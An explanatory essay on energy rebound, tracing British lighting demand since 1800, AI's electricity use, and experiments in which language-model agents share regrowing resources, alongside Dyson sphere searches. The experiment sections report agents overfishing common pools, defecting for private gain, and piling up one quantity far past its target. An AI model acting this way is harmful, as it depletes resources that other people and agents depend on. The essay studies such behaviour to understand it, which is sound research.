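Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, pieced together prices and quantities from 1711 onwards. They took candle prices from the records of institutions that had bought candles for centuries, such as Eton College, several Oxford and Cambridge colleges and the Navy. Their gas prices start in 1823, petroleum prices in 1857 and electricity prices in 1898. To get the price of light, they combined these with the efficiency of the lamps:

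price of light = price of fuel / light per unit of fuel

According to *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2015), a gas lamp of the late 1820s gave 130 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour, and one of 1916 gave 870. Even at the same gas price, light from the later lamp would have been 85 percent cheaper.

Some of the historical data are rough. National figures for gas use begin only in 1881, so for earlier years Fouquet and Pearson scaled up figures from London. They also had to estimate how much of each fuel went on lighting, and for most years they relied on both numbers and descriptive evidence. Their prices leave out the cost of the lamps because they found too little data on it.

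| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (pounds of 2000) | Light per person (thousand lumen-hours) | Total light (billion lumen-hours) | Energy for light (terawatt-hours, rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 13 | 355 | 3 |
| 1900 | 250 | 255 | 10,500 | 12 to 81 |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100 | 155,000 | 13 |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 13,000 | 775,000 | 15 to 66 |

The last column divides total light by the efficiency of typical lamps. These efficiencies are about 65 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour for tallow candles, 130 to 870 for gas lamps, 11,700 for filament bulbs and 53,000 for compact fluorescent bulbs.

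Between 1800 and 2000, the real price of light fell about 3,000-fold and total use of light rose about 40,000-fold. Population growth alone would have raised use less than fourfold. Lamps in 2000 gave at least 180 times as much light per unit of energy as tallow candles had, yet lighting used at least 50 times as much energy as in 1800.

Energy use for lighting rose at least 40-fold in the nineteenth century. Between 1900 and 1950, light use grew 15-fold with little or no increase in energy, because filament bulbs were much more efficient than gas lamps. Energy use probably rose again after 1950. Lamps improved little between the 1930s and the 1990s, so light must have become cheaper mainly because electricity did. Cheaper energy raises energy use if people respond to price at all, but an efficiency gain doesn't always do so.

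These figures measure only the electricity that reaches the lamp. A power station that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity uses three times as much energy as it delivers, so lighting may well have used more fuel in 2000 than in 1900.

### How the response changed with wealth

Incomes also rose about tenfold over the two centuries, and richer people buy more light at any price. To separate the effects of income and price, Fouquet and Pearson estimated an income elasticity, the percentage change in demand for a 1 percent change in income, alongside the price elasticity. They estimated both for every 50-year period from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008, then, for each year, averaged the estimates from all the periods that included it.

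| Decade | Income elasticity | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1860s | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1890s | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1900s | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 1950s | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2000s | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Doubling the efficiency of lamps would raise energy use by 62 percent if the price elasticity were 1.7, but lower it by 29 percent if the elasticity were 0.5. On these estimates, better lamps increased energy use until about 1900 and have reduced it since, though by less than they would have if people had not used more light.

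The height and timing of the peak are doubtful. For the years from about 1850 to 1870, the method gave income elasticities between −2 and −10, which would mean that people used far less light as they got richer. Fouquet and Pearson had no satisfactory explanation for those estimates and left them out. They also concede that their elasticities may be artefacts of the method. The peak also fits their data badly. Between 1850 and 1900 the price of light fell about tenfold and use per person rose about 20-fold, but a price elasticity of 1.6 would have raised use 42-fold even if incomes had not doubled.

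The contrast between the two centuries is more reliable. In the nineteenth century the price of light fell 32-fold, incomes nearly doubled and light per person rose about 230-fold. The price elasticity must have averaged more than 1 unless the income elasticity was above 3. In the twentieth century the price fell 100-fold and incomes rose fivefold, but light per person rose only about 50-fold. A price elasticity of 1 would have produced a 100-fold rise even if higher incomes had made no difference.

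This calculation still attributes to price some changes that had other causes. Many households could not afford to install gas pipes, and gas companies only began to reach them in the 1890s, with coin meters. Kerosene lamps, which were much cheaper to buy, had given poorer people better light from the 1860s. If wider access alone raised use fourfold, and the income elasticity was 1, the price elasticity for the century would fall to about 1. This correction matters for estimating the effect of a more efficient lamp by itself, but less for estimating the effect of growing capability, since gas mains, coin meters and cheap lamps were all part of the same advance.

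Fouquet and Pearson suggest that light becomes much more valuable once there is enough of it. A single candle lets a household finish its chores, but brighter light lets people work, study and meet at night, which increases demand for light. By the middle of the twentieth century, these activities had become part of ordinary life, and cheaper light made less difference.

Comparisons between households show the same pattern. Fouquet and Pearson cite a study of poor rural households in India in the 1990s that found a rebound of 50 to 200 percent for lighting. A review of research on household lighting in general put the rebound at 5 to 20 percent.

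Forecasts depend heavily on whether elasticities are assumed to stay constant or fall. In 2010, researchers led by Tsao assumed that both elasticities would stay at 1 and projected that by 2030 the world would use ten times as much light and twice as much energy to produce it. Fouquet and Pearson doubted that one pair of elasticities could describe countries at every stage of development. For Britain, they expected the European Union's ban on filament bulbs to bring a modest saving, which rising incomes and perhaps new uses for light would gradually erode.

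### Heating, transport and the next service

Fouquet found a similar rise and fall for heating and passenger transport in a wider study. Income elasticities in Britain peaked in the nineteenth century at about 2.3 for heating, 3.0 for transport and 4.0 for lighting, then took almost a hundred years to fall to 1. Price elasticities for transport and lighting peaked at about 1.5 in the 1870s and 1880s, when the average income was between $4,000 and $5,000 in 2010 dollars. Values in rich countries today are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, so between half and nine-tenths of an efficiency gain directly saves energy.

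Fouquet explains this by the order in which people satisfy their wants. The poorest spend what they have on food and cooking. With more money, people heat their homes, and once they are warm enough, they spend more on travel, light and entertainment. At that point they respond less to cheaper heating but still respond strongly to cheaper travel.

A society's total energy use can therefore behave differently from its use for any one service. Suppose an old service uses 100 units of energy and has an elasticity of 0.3, and a new one uses 1 unit and has an elasticity of 1.5. If both become ten times as efficient, the old service needs 20 units and the new one 3.2, so the total falls from 101 to 23. A second tenfold gain lowers it to 14, but a third raises it to 32 and a fourth to 100, nearly all of it for the new service. If that service later becomes as ordinary as electric light, its elasticity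 should drop too, and the total will fall until another service takes its place.

Demand for cooling is growing quickly. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects cooling to overtake heating in 2026, according to its latest *World Energy Outlook*. The agency also expects cooling to account for 40 percent of the growth in useful energy over the next decade. Useful energy is what remains after losses in engines, boilers and other equipment. Some of the growth in cooling comes from a warming planet rather than a new want, and that warming is itself largely a result of earlier energy use.

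Other countries may not follow Britain's path. If they did, income elasticities in China would have peaked shortly before 2015, and India's would have been approaching their peak. Fouquet warns that people in these countries can already buy energy services much more cheaply than Victorians with the same income could, so their demand may rise more smoothly. The argument that new services can restart the cycle also rests on few cases. Heating, transport and light all met needs that people had long before the steam engine, and nobody knows what new needs will emerge.

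### How much of the saving survives in a whole economy?

Because of indirect rebounds, a low elasticity for each service doesn't guarantee a large saving for the whole economy. One study in Santetti's review, of Austrian households, estimated the direct rebound from more efficient use of fossil fuels at 8 to 12 percent and the economy-wide rebound at 65 percent. Most of the lost savings came from indirect effects, which data on single services don't capture.

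Estimates for whole economies vary enormously:

| Economy | Rebound | Method |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30% at first, 50% in the long run | simulated economy |
| Spain | 75% and 87% in two studies | simulated economy |
| United Kingdom and United States, 1980–2010 | 13% | production function |
| China, 1980–2010 | over 100% | production function |
| United States, 1995–2009 | 104% | production function |
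| South Korea, 1995–2009 | 300% | production function |
| 55 countries, 1980–2010 | 90% at first, −36% in the long run | statistical |
| United States and four European countries | 78% to 101% | statistical |

A rebound of 300 percent means that energy use rose by twice as much as engineers expected it to fall. A negative rebound means that people saved even more than expected. The two production-function estimates for the United States, 13 and 104 percent, cover overlapping years, so a large part of the disagreement must come from the methods. The results of the simulated economies depend heavily on the chosen elasticities, and the simulations usually assume perfect competition.

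Statistical studies impose fewer assumptions on the data, but they have to infer efficiency gains. Santetti models how energy use, economic activity and the oil price move together in the United States, and treats any drop in energy use beyond what the model predicts as an efficiency gain. Almost all of the saving disappeared within about three years. In some models for the 1990s, energy use ended up higher than before.

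An unexpected drop in energy use can have other causes, though, such as an unusually mild winter. Even in seasonally adjusted data, energy use would fall and then rise again when normal weather returned. This would appear in the model as a rebound of about 100 percent, although no one was responding to an efficiency gain. Including more economic variables, as the study of the United States and four European countries did, makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

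The evidence suggests that rebound cancels a considerable part of the potential energy savings from efficiency gains, often more than half. Backfire is more plausible for fast-growing economies than for rich ones. The size of the rebound also depends on policy. In the Austrian model, a 43 percent tax on fossil fuel use would cancel it entirely.

### World energy use since 1965

World energy use has kept rising while lamps, cars and computers have become more efficient. By Gurovich's figures, it quadrupled between 1965 and 2024, from 4.95 terawatts to about 20. Gurovich tested Kardashev's assumption of 1 percent annual growth against this record and rejected it, because actual growth was about twice as fast.

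The rejection is weaker evidence against Kardashev's general picture than it might seem. He had chosen 1 percent as a cautious figure, and finding that it was too cautious is hardly evidence that civilizations stop growing.

Gurovich nevertheless concludes that growth has been slower than exponential and that civilizations on a path like ours are unlikely to build Dyson spheres. The data don't establish this, since a straight line and an exponential curve fit the record equally well. The straight line adds 0.244 terawatts every year, so its growth rate had fallen to 1.2 percent by 2024. By 2054 the line would reach 27 terawatts and the exponential curve 37, so another few decades of data could show which fits better.

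Gurovich also objects that the exponential, which rises steadily, can't reproduce the falls in energy use in years such as 2009 and 2020, but a rising straight line can't either. Gurovich calculated the uncertainty in the growth rate as if each year's deviation from the trend were independent, but acknowledges that deviations tend to persist from one year to the next. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the stated range of 1.94 to 2.08 percent suggests. Gurovich also acknowledges that the test covers only one civilization over 60 years.

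Gurovich proposes accounting for how well a civilization uses its energy by dividing world energy use by the computing rate of the Bitcoin network, whose machines compete to solve numerical puzzles. This ratio fell by 14 orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024, but it would have fallen even if the machines had not improved, because people kept adding more of them. It mostly reflects Bitcoin's growth and is a poor measure of how efficiently people heat homes or move goods.

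### AI: less energy per task, more electricity in total

In computing, we can observe the process as it happens. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, faster than efficiency has ever improved in any other use of energy. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now.

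Better chips can explain only part of this. The energy needed for a logic operation has fallen by an average of only about 1.4-fold a year since 1950. If chips have continued at roughly that pace, the rest of the tenfold gain, about sevenfold a year, must come from software and better ways of running the chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

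Kaplan adds that most of the models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at a third of their top speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 60 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 0.01 percent of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025. This estimate excludes cooling and the experiments that come before the final training run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with many more experiments to run has no reason to buy fewer chips when each one takes less computing.

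Total electricity use has kept rising. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and that use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts the world's electricity use at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres accounted for 1.7 percent of the total and about 8 percent of the year's increase. Their electricity use equals only 0.3 percent of the world's total energy supply. Rice University reported 788 terawatt-hours for data centres in the same year, more than 60 percent above the IEA's estimate. Estimates can differ this much partly because companies disclose little about their energy use.

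The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, and AI-focused ones to triple their use. If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year until then, AI data centres would have to do 300,000 times as many of today's tasks to triple their electricity use. It's hard to imagine what anyone would do with so many. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) says that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text in a year than all the adults on Earth could read.

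People's time therefore limits demand for text that they read, much as people want little more light in a room once they can see well. Kauf concludes that the projected growth depends on new kinds of use, such as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody has to read most of what an agent writes while it works. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can each take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If one query in 100 became a task that took 1,000 times as much energy, the average energy per query would rise 11-fold, enough to cancel a year's gain in efficiency.

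### How strongly does demand for AI respond?

The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. If AI-focused data centres did each task with a tenth of the energy but used 1.5 times as much electricity, they must have done 15 times as many tasks. Treating all of that growth as a response to efficiency gives an elasticity of 1.2. But major providers reported three times as many active users. If the new users came for other reasons, only the fivefold growth in tasks per user counts, and the elasticity is 0.7.

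Estimates of use based on revenue are higher. Providers' revenue rose fivefold over about the same period. If the price of a task fell tenfold, as its energy use did, customers must have bought 50 times as many tasks.

| Evidence | Change in a year | Elasticity, counting all growth | Elasticity, counting growth per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in AI-focused data centres | × 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
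| Revenue of major AI providers | × 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The two rows can't both be right, since one implies 15 times as many tasks and the other 50 times. Prices may have fallen less than energy use per task, because customers also pay for chips, buildings and staff. AI-focused data centres also train new models, and that work doesn't follow the number of tasks customers buy. More seriously, the models improved. Someone who starts paying for AI because it can now write a working program is responding to a better product, and would have bought it at the old price too. Attributing such purchases to lower prices overstates the elasticity.

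Shortages push the estimates in the other direction. Data centre companies have had to wait for chips, transformers, gas turbines and grid connections, so electricity use may have grown more slowly than demand. Together, the figures don't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1. The estimates of 0.5 to 0.94 are for cloud computing, an older and more settled product, so they don't show this either.

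Counting tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, would not solve the problem. A model that reasons at length may produce thousands of tokens for a one-line answer, and a better model might reach the same answer with a tenth as many. Token use could therefore rise sharply with little benefit to customers, or stay level while they get much more of what they want. AI has no equivalent of the lumen-hour, a unit whose meaning stays the same when the technology changes. Until researchers find one, they can measure how much electricity AI uses and how much people spend on AI, but not how much service people get from it.

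### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

AI also affects energy use outside data centres, and by 2035 this could change energy demand by more than the computers' own electricity use. The IEA, working with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, modelled how much AI might raise productivity task by task and how the extra economic growth would affect energy demand. It found that demand in 2035 would be 1 to 4 percent higher than without the productivity gains. The increase is small because most of the extra growth would occur in knowledge-intensive services and in rich countries, where additional output takes relatively little energy.

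The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 percent of final energy consumption, if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. In energy-intensive industries, where energy is a large share of costs and profit margins are thin, better control of production could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points. The full saving is far from certain, because a survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest obstacle to using AI.

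These numbers allow a rough estimate of the net effect. One to 4 percent of today's energy supply is 6 to 24 exajoules, and the electricity that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030 would add about 3.4. Subtracting the full saving of 13 gives a range from a net reduction of about 4 exajoules to a net increase of about 14. But when AI helps a factory save energy, that efficiency gain also has a rebound. If the rebound were 58 percent, the average in the modelling studies that CREDS reviewed, only about 5.5 exajoules of the saving would remain, and the net increase would be 4 to 22 exajoules. The increase could be smaller, because the estimate for economic growth may already include part of that rebound.

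These are changes of a few percent at most. The IEA finds that energy policies and technologies affect total demand much more than the growth AI might bring. Its analysis treats AI as a moderate boost to the existing economy up to 2035. It did not model an economy in which AI systems did most of the work and decided for themselves what to build.

### What a building boom can show

Large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, much of it for data centres, and the IEA expects this to rise by another 75 percent in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. This spending shows that the companies expect demand for computing to keep growing even as each task becomes cheaper. Their forecasts already account for efficiency, so the spending is some evidence that better chips and algorithms will not soon make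 new data centres unnecessary.

Data centre investment is weaker evidence about long-run demand. Companies may build because they fear losing customers to a rival that builds first, so total capacity could exceed what customers end up wanting. Investment has also outgrown what companies can fund themselves, and the IEA warns that it therefore depends on investor sentiment. Plans are even weaker evidence. In the United States, developers have started to clear land or build for only about a fifth of the gas-fired power projects they have announced for data centres.

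Shortages hold back construction now, which can hide demand, but they also lead companies to reserve more than they need. The IEA notes that data centre operators often request larger grid connections than they use at first. A half-empty data centre would count as growth in investment but add little to electricity use.

Even an accurate measure of today's demand might soon be out of date. From 1850 to 1900, Britain's use of light grew by about 7 percent a year. Had that rate continued, people in 2000 would have used 12 times as much light as they did. Growth slowed even though light kept getting cheaper, because people already had most of the light they wanted. Demand for AI might slow in the same way if people are the ones using its output, since they have only so many hours in a day. Agents that work for other agents would not face that limit, and how much computing they used would depend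 on what they or their owners were trying to achieve.

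## Experiments on restraint with people and AI agents

Experiments can show how much an agent takes when the choice is its own, which figures for electricity and spending can't. Researchers give agents a resource, set the rules and record what the agents do with it. Many experiments use a shared resource that regrows, but that the agents can ruin by taking too much too soon.

### A lake that regrows

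Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, use a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month five fishers choose how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit of 100. If S is the stock at the start of a month and H the total catch, the next month starts with

min(100, 2 × (S − H))

A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 for each fisher. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

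Even slight overfishing destroys the stock. If each fisher takes 11 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month after catching 195 tons in total. At 10 tons each, they would have caught 600 tons in a year.

One fisher can still gain from overfishing if the others make up for it by catching less. Suppose one takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The next month starts with 80 tons, and the stock recovers fully if all five then take only 6 each. Over the two months, the one who overfished gets 26 tons and the others get 16 each. To do well, a group needs to foresee what will happen to the stock and keep its members from exploiting one another.

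The fishers in this game leave fish in the lake so that they can catch three times as many later. A group that plays well therefore uses more of the resource in the end, which makes this kind of restraint different from selective use. To learn whether capable agents would leave a resource alone, we would need to know what they do with fish they could safely take.

### Intelligence and cooperation among students

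Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied whether more intelligent people are better at giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. They gave university students an intelligence test and, on a later day, put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

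In the main game, two players each chose whether to cooperate. Each got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 12 and the other got 50. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner. Higher and lower scorers cooperated about equally often at first, but the rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent among higher scorers and stayed at about 40 percent among lower scorers.

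Much of the gap came from lower scorers who defected after both partners had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points immediately but lost them 23 in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating too. Proto and colleagues interpret this as a failure to carry out a plan that the player understands. In games where breaking an arrangement brought no immediate gain, both groups kept to it equally well.

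When the chance of another round was only 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session, so the higher scorers were not more generous in general. The payoffs help explain this. If every player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects, cooperating is the better choice when at least 16 percent of players are cooperators and the chance of another round is 75 percent. At a 50 percent chance, that threshold rises to 38 percent.

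Cooperation also depended on who else was playing. Sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers had about as much cooperation as sessions with only higher scorers. But Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players each other's scores reduced cooperation, because higher scorers trusted lower scorers less.

These games have no stock that can run out. James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker used a shared pool, but they varied people's power instead of their intelligence. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) describes how each player in a group of four made one decision about how much to take from a pool of $120. Every $3 taken was worth $1 to the player who took it, and the four shared whatever was left. Taking $3 therefore gained the taker 25 cents and cost each of the others 75 cents. In some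 groups one player, the "king", chose last and could take everything that remained. Giving one player this power undermined the cooperation that groups of equals had achieved, so greater power can increase what people take even if their intelligence stays the same.

### AI agents in the same position

Piatti and colleagues built their lake as one of three settings in GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a resource for 12 months. The other two settings are a pasture and a river that factories pollute, and both use the same arithmetic as the lake. After each harvest, the agents see what the others took and can talk. Each model played each setting five times.

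Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept a resource going for the whole year. GPT-4o did best, with 8 successes in 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. In total, 25 of 195 runs succeeded. Most of the weaker models ruined the resource almost immediately, largely because they did not work out the long-term effects of what they took.

A one-sentence hint about what would happen if everyone took more than the safe amount helped considerably. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found that large models could succeed with or without the hint, while small ones failed without it. In mixed groups, a strong model could lead a weaker one to take less. In GovSim, greater capability generally went with more restraint, as greater intelligence did among the students.

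Later experiments with newer models show a less orderly pattern. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) changes the fishery so that each of the five agents needs seven units a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. Together they need 35 units a round. A lake that stays at 100 can supply 50, but one that shrinks to 65 eventually supplies only 32.5, and one that shrinks to 56 only 28. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

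| Model | Lake stays at 100 | Shrinks to 65 | Shrinks to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only five runs. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent would succeed in all five about 8 percent of the time, so most of the differences in the first column could be luck.

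Two of the models failed in opposite ways when the lake stayed at 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round, and its lakes collapsed after two or three rounds. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, and its lakes lasted all 12 rounds. Judged only by the state of the lake, it succeeded, but on average more than three of the five agents starved.

GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to selective use. Its agents caught an average of seven units each, exactly what they needed, and left 15 of the 50 safe units in the lake every round. But they also caught about seven each in the lakes that shrank to 65, all of which collapsed after eight rounds. Agents with more foresight would have taken more while fish were plentiful and saved the extra for later. The agents' apparent restraint may have been a habit of taking the amount that the rules made necessary.

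Rehm also let agents write laws and vote on them. In the lake that stayed at 100, this raised the success rate across all models from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The laws made little difference in the shrinking lakes. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, a 2026 study of agents competing for limited capacity, likewise finds that sophistication can help or harm a group, depending on the capacity available per agent.

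### Agents that could take everything

Borah adapted the human experiment with kings for AI agents, using a pool that regrows over 12 rounds. With four equal agents, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3 each kept the pool going in all five runs, and o4-mini did so in two. When one agent chose last and could take whatever was left, GPT-4o still succeeded every time, but GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 succeeded every time when the last agent had the same limit as the others, so the lack of a limit caused its failures.

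Poor arithmetic can't explain most of these failures. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable harvest in all 50 questions, yet its pools collapsed in the first round with a king.

Agents could also keep the pool alive while taking a lot from it. As in the human version, they shared the value of whatever they left, so a group that took nothing would have earned the most, $1,440 over the 12 rounds. Groups of GPT-5 agents took the whole safe harvest and earned $925. Groups of agents using GPT-4o, an older model, took about four-fifths of it and earned more, $1,052, because they left more in the pool. Each GPT-5 agent had a reason to take its full share, since it gained a little from every unit it took while the others bore most of the loss.

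### Why did some reasoning models contribute less?

In a public-goods game, agents decide how much to give instead of how much to take. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each round. The agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. The experiment multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, each token given returned only 0.23 tokens to the giver, but everyone did better if everyone gave.

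| Player | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The models from o3-mini down are reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. All of them gave less than the conventional models. A common argument in o1-mini's explanations was that giving nothing maximized its own payoff.

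Reasoning itself may not make models selfish. The three versions of o3-mini are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and their average contributions rose with reasoning effort. This is weak evidence, because the high-effort average comes from a single run in which nearly a third of contributions were 5 tokens or less. But it suggests that the gap between reasoning and conventional models may come from how companies trained them.

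Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximize its own payoff in a repeated game against a cooperative partner. The model learned to defect, and it was also more selfish than the original model in other tasks, such as dividing money. Because the experiment compares one model before and after training, differences between companies or model sizes can't explain the result. It shows that rewarding selfish play in one game can make a model more selfish in other tasks, but it doesn't test whether greater capability makes an agent selfish.

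More reasoning did help in Rehm's most severe fishery. When agents could make laws, letting the same models reason at length raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. In all 11 successful runs, the agents survived by removing members until the group was small enough for the lake to support, rather than by sharing the fish among all five.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) finds that more capable models sometimes help less than weaker ones, even when helping has no downside for them. Some models understood the task but didn't help until they received a tiny reward for it, while others tried to help but did the task badly. A low cooperation score can therefore mean that a model didn't try to help or that it lacked the skill.

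### When enough is enough

An agent can also have a target that it should neither fall short of nor exceed, as the body does with temperature. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks of 100 steps. At each step, the model chose how much to add to a quantity that also drifted at random, and it saw a reward that fell if the quantity went above or below the target.

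Both models could mostly hold one quantity at its target. With two independent quantities, they often started well and then kept increasing one while neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its additions to one quantity by five units at a time, to 10, 15, 20 and so on. By step 99 it was adding 325 units per step, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target.

In another task, the models could divide ten units between two quantities at each step. More of either was always better, but each added unit was worth less than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, then put all ten into the same quantity from step 11 onwards. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. If the returns had been logarithmic, another unit of the smaller quantity would at that point have been worth seven times as much as another unit of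 the larger. A hint to balance the two helped but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximizing a single goal, or that they may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The second explanation would fit a series such as 10, 15, 20 very well. In either case, the excess resources lowered the models' rewards, so usefulness does not explain why the models gathered them. This behavior looks more like a loss of control than instrumental convergence, although a similar failure in an agent that controlled real machinery could still waste a great deal.

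The results are also relevant to proposals to train diminishing returns into AI systems. Describing such returns to a model does not guarantee that it will act on them, though training might work better. Both models were small, so the experiment can't show whether more capable models would keep to a target more reliably.

### Isolating the effect of capability

The wording of a prompt can affect an agent's behavior as much as the model does. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that if a prompt gives a group target and a number of rounds, an agent can look cooperative just by dividing one by the other. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves out GovSim's hint because the hint supplies the reasoning that the agents are supposed to produce. In Rehm's experiments, a single sentence could raise the share of agents that approved their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. The tragedy of the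 commons also very likely appears many times in models' training text, so they may recognize the game and give the expected answer.

The stakes were also small. The students earned about £20 on average, and the AI agents' fish and tokens had no use outside the game. Neither experiment shows what an agent would do with a resource that could advance its goals for years.

The hardest problem is that GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in the examples and rewards used to train them, as well as in capability. A better comparison would use versions of one model trained with the same data and rewards but different amounts of computation, or a single model given different amounts of time to reason. Researchers would first check that every version could calculate the safe harvest, so that they didn't mistake an error for greed. They would also vary the wording, leave out hints and run each condition hundreds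 of times.

Each version would then be tested in three lakes. In the first, overfishing would hurt the agent that did it. In the second, it would hurt only the others. In the third, the agent would already have all it needed and could take more without harming anyone. If capability only improves planning, the more capable versions should take less in the first lake, but not necessarily in the other two. If capability itself makes agents more restrained, they should take less in all three. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with an open-ended goal, such as earning as much as possible, because an agent that stops at seven fish when it needs seven might not stop if it could sell the rest.

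## What telescopes show about energy use by other civilizations

We can't test experimentally whether an agent would use a star's energy, but astronomers can look for civilizations that have been able to. If one built a Dyson sphere around its star, infrared telescopes could detect the waste heat from far away.

### How warm would a Dyson sphere be?

A complete sphere has to radiate as much power from its outer surface as it absorbs from its star. If L is the star's luminosity, R the sphere's radius and σ a physical constant, Wright gives the temperature as

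T = (L / 4πσR²)^(1/4)

A star like the Sun has a luminosity, L, of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. A sphere enclosing the star at Earth's distance would radiate about 1,360 watts per square metre, have a temperature of 394 kelvin (about 120°C), and shine most brightly at a wavelength of 7 micrometres. A sparse swarm of flat panels radiating from both faces would be cooler, at about 330 kelvin.

Stars like the Sun give off little of their light in the mid-infrared, so even a partial Dyson sphere would stand out there. A sphere at 300 kelvin that captured a tenth of the starlight would dim the star by 10 percent in visible light but make it about 60 times as bright at 12 micrometres.

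Builders could make a Dyson sphere harder to detect by making it larger and colder, but they would gain little extra useful work. Halving the temperature from 394 kelvin requires 16 times the surface area and raises the maximum efficiency only from 93 to 97 percent. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) finds that adding mass beyond a small sphere brings an extremely small return. Computation is a partial exception, because Landauer's limit is lower at lower temperatures. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible, and had material to spare, might therefore build cold spheres that most searches would miss.

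Warm dust around a star can look like a partial Dyson sphere, so an infrared excess doesn't prove that a civilization built one. The absence of an excess does rule out a warm sphere above a certain size, unless the builders send their energy away in another form, such as a radio beam.

### Five million stars and seven candidates

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for partial Dyson spheres in the Milky Way. For the project, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) examined about 5 million stars within 980 light-years, combining visible and near-infrared measurements with mid-infrared data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky. They looked for spheres at 100 to 700 kelvin that captured at least a tenth of their star's light.

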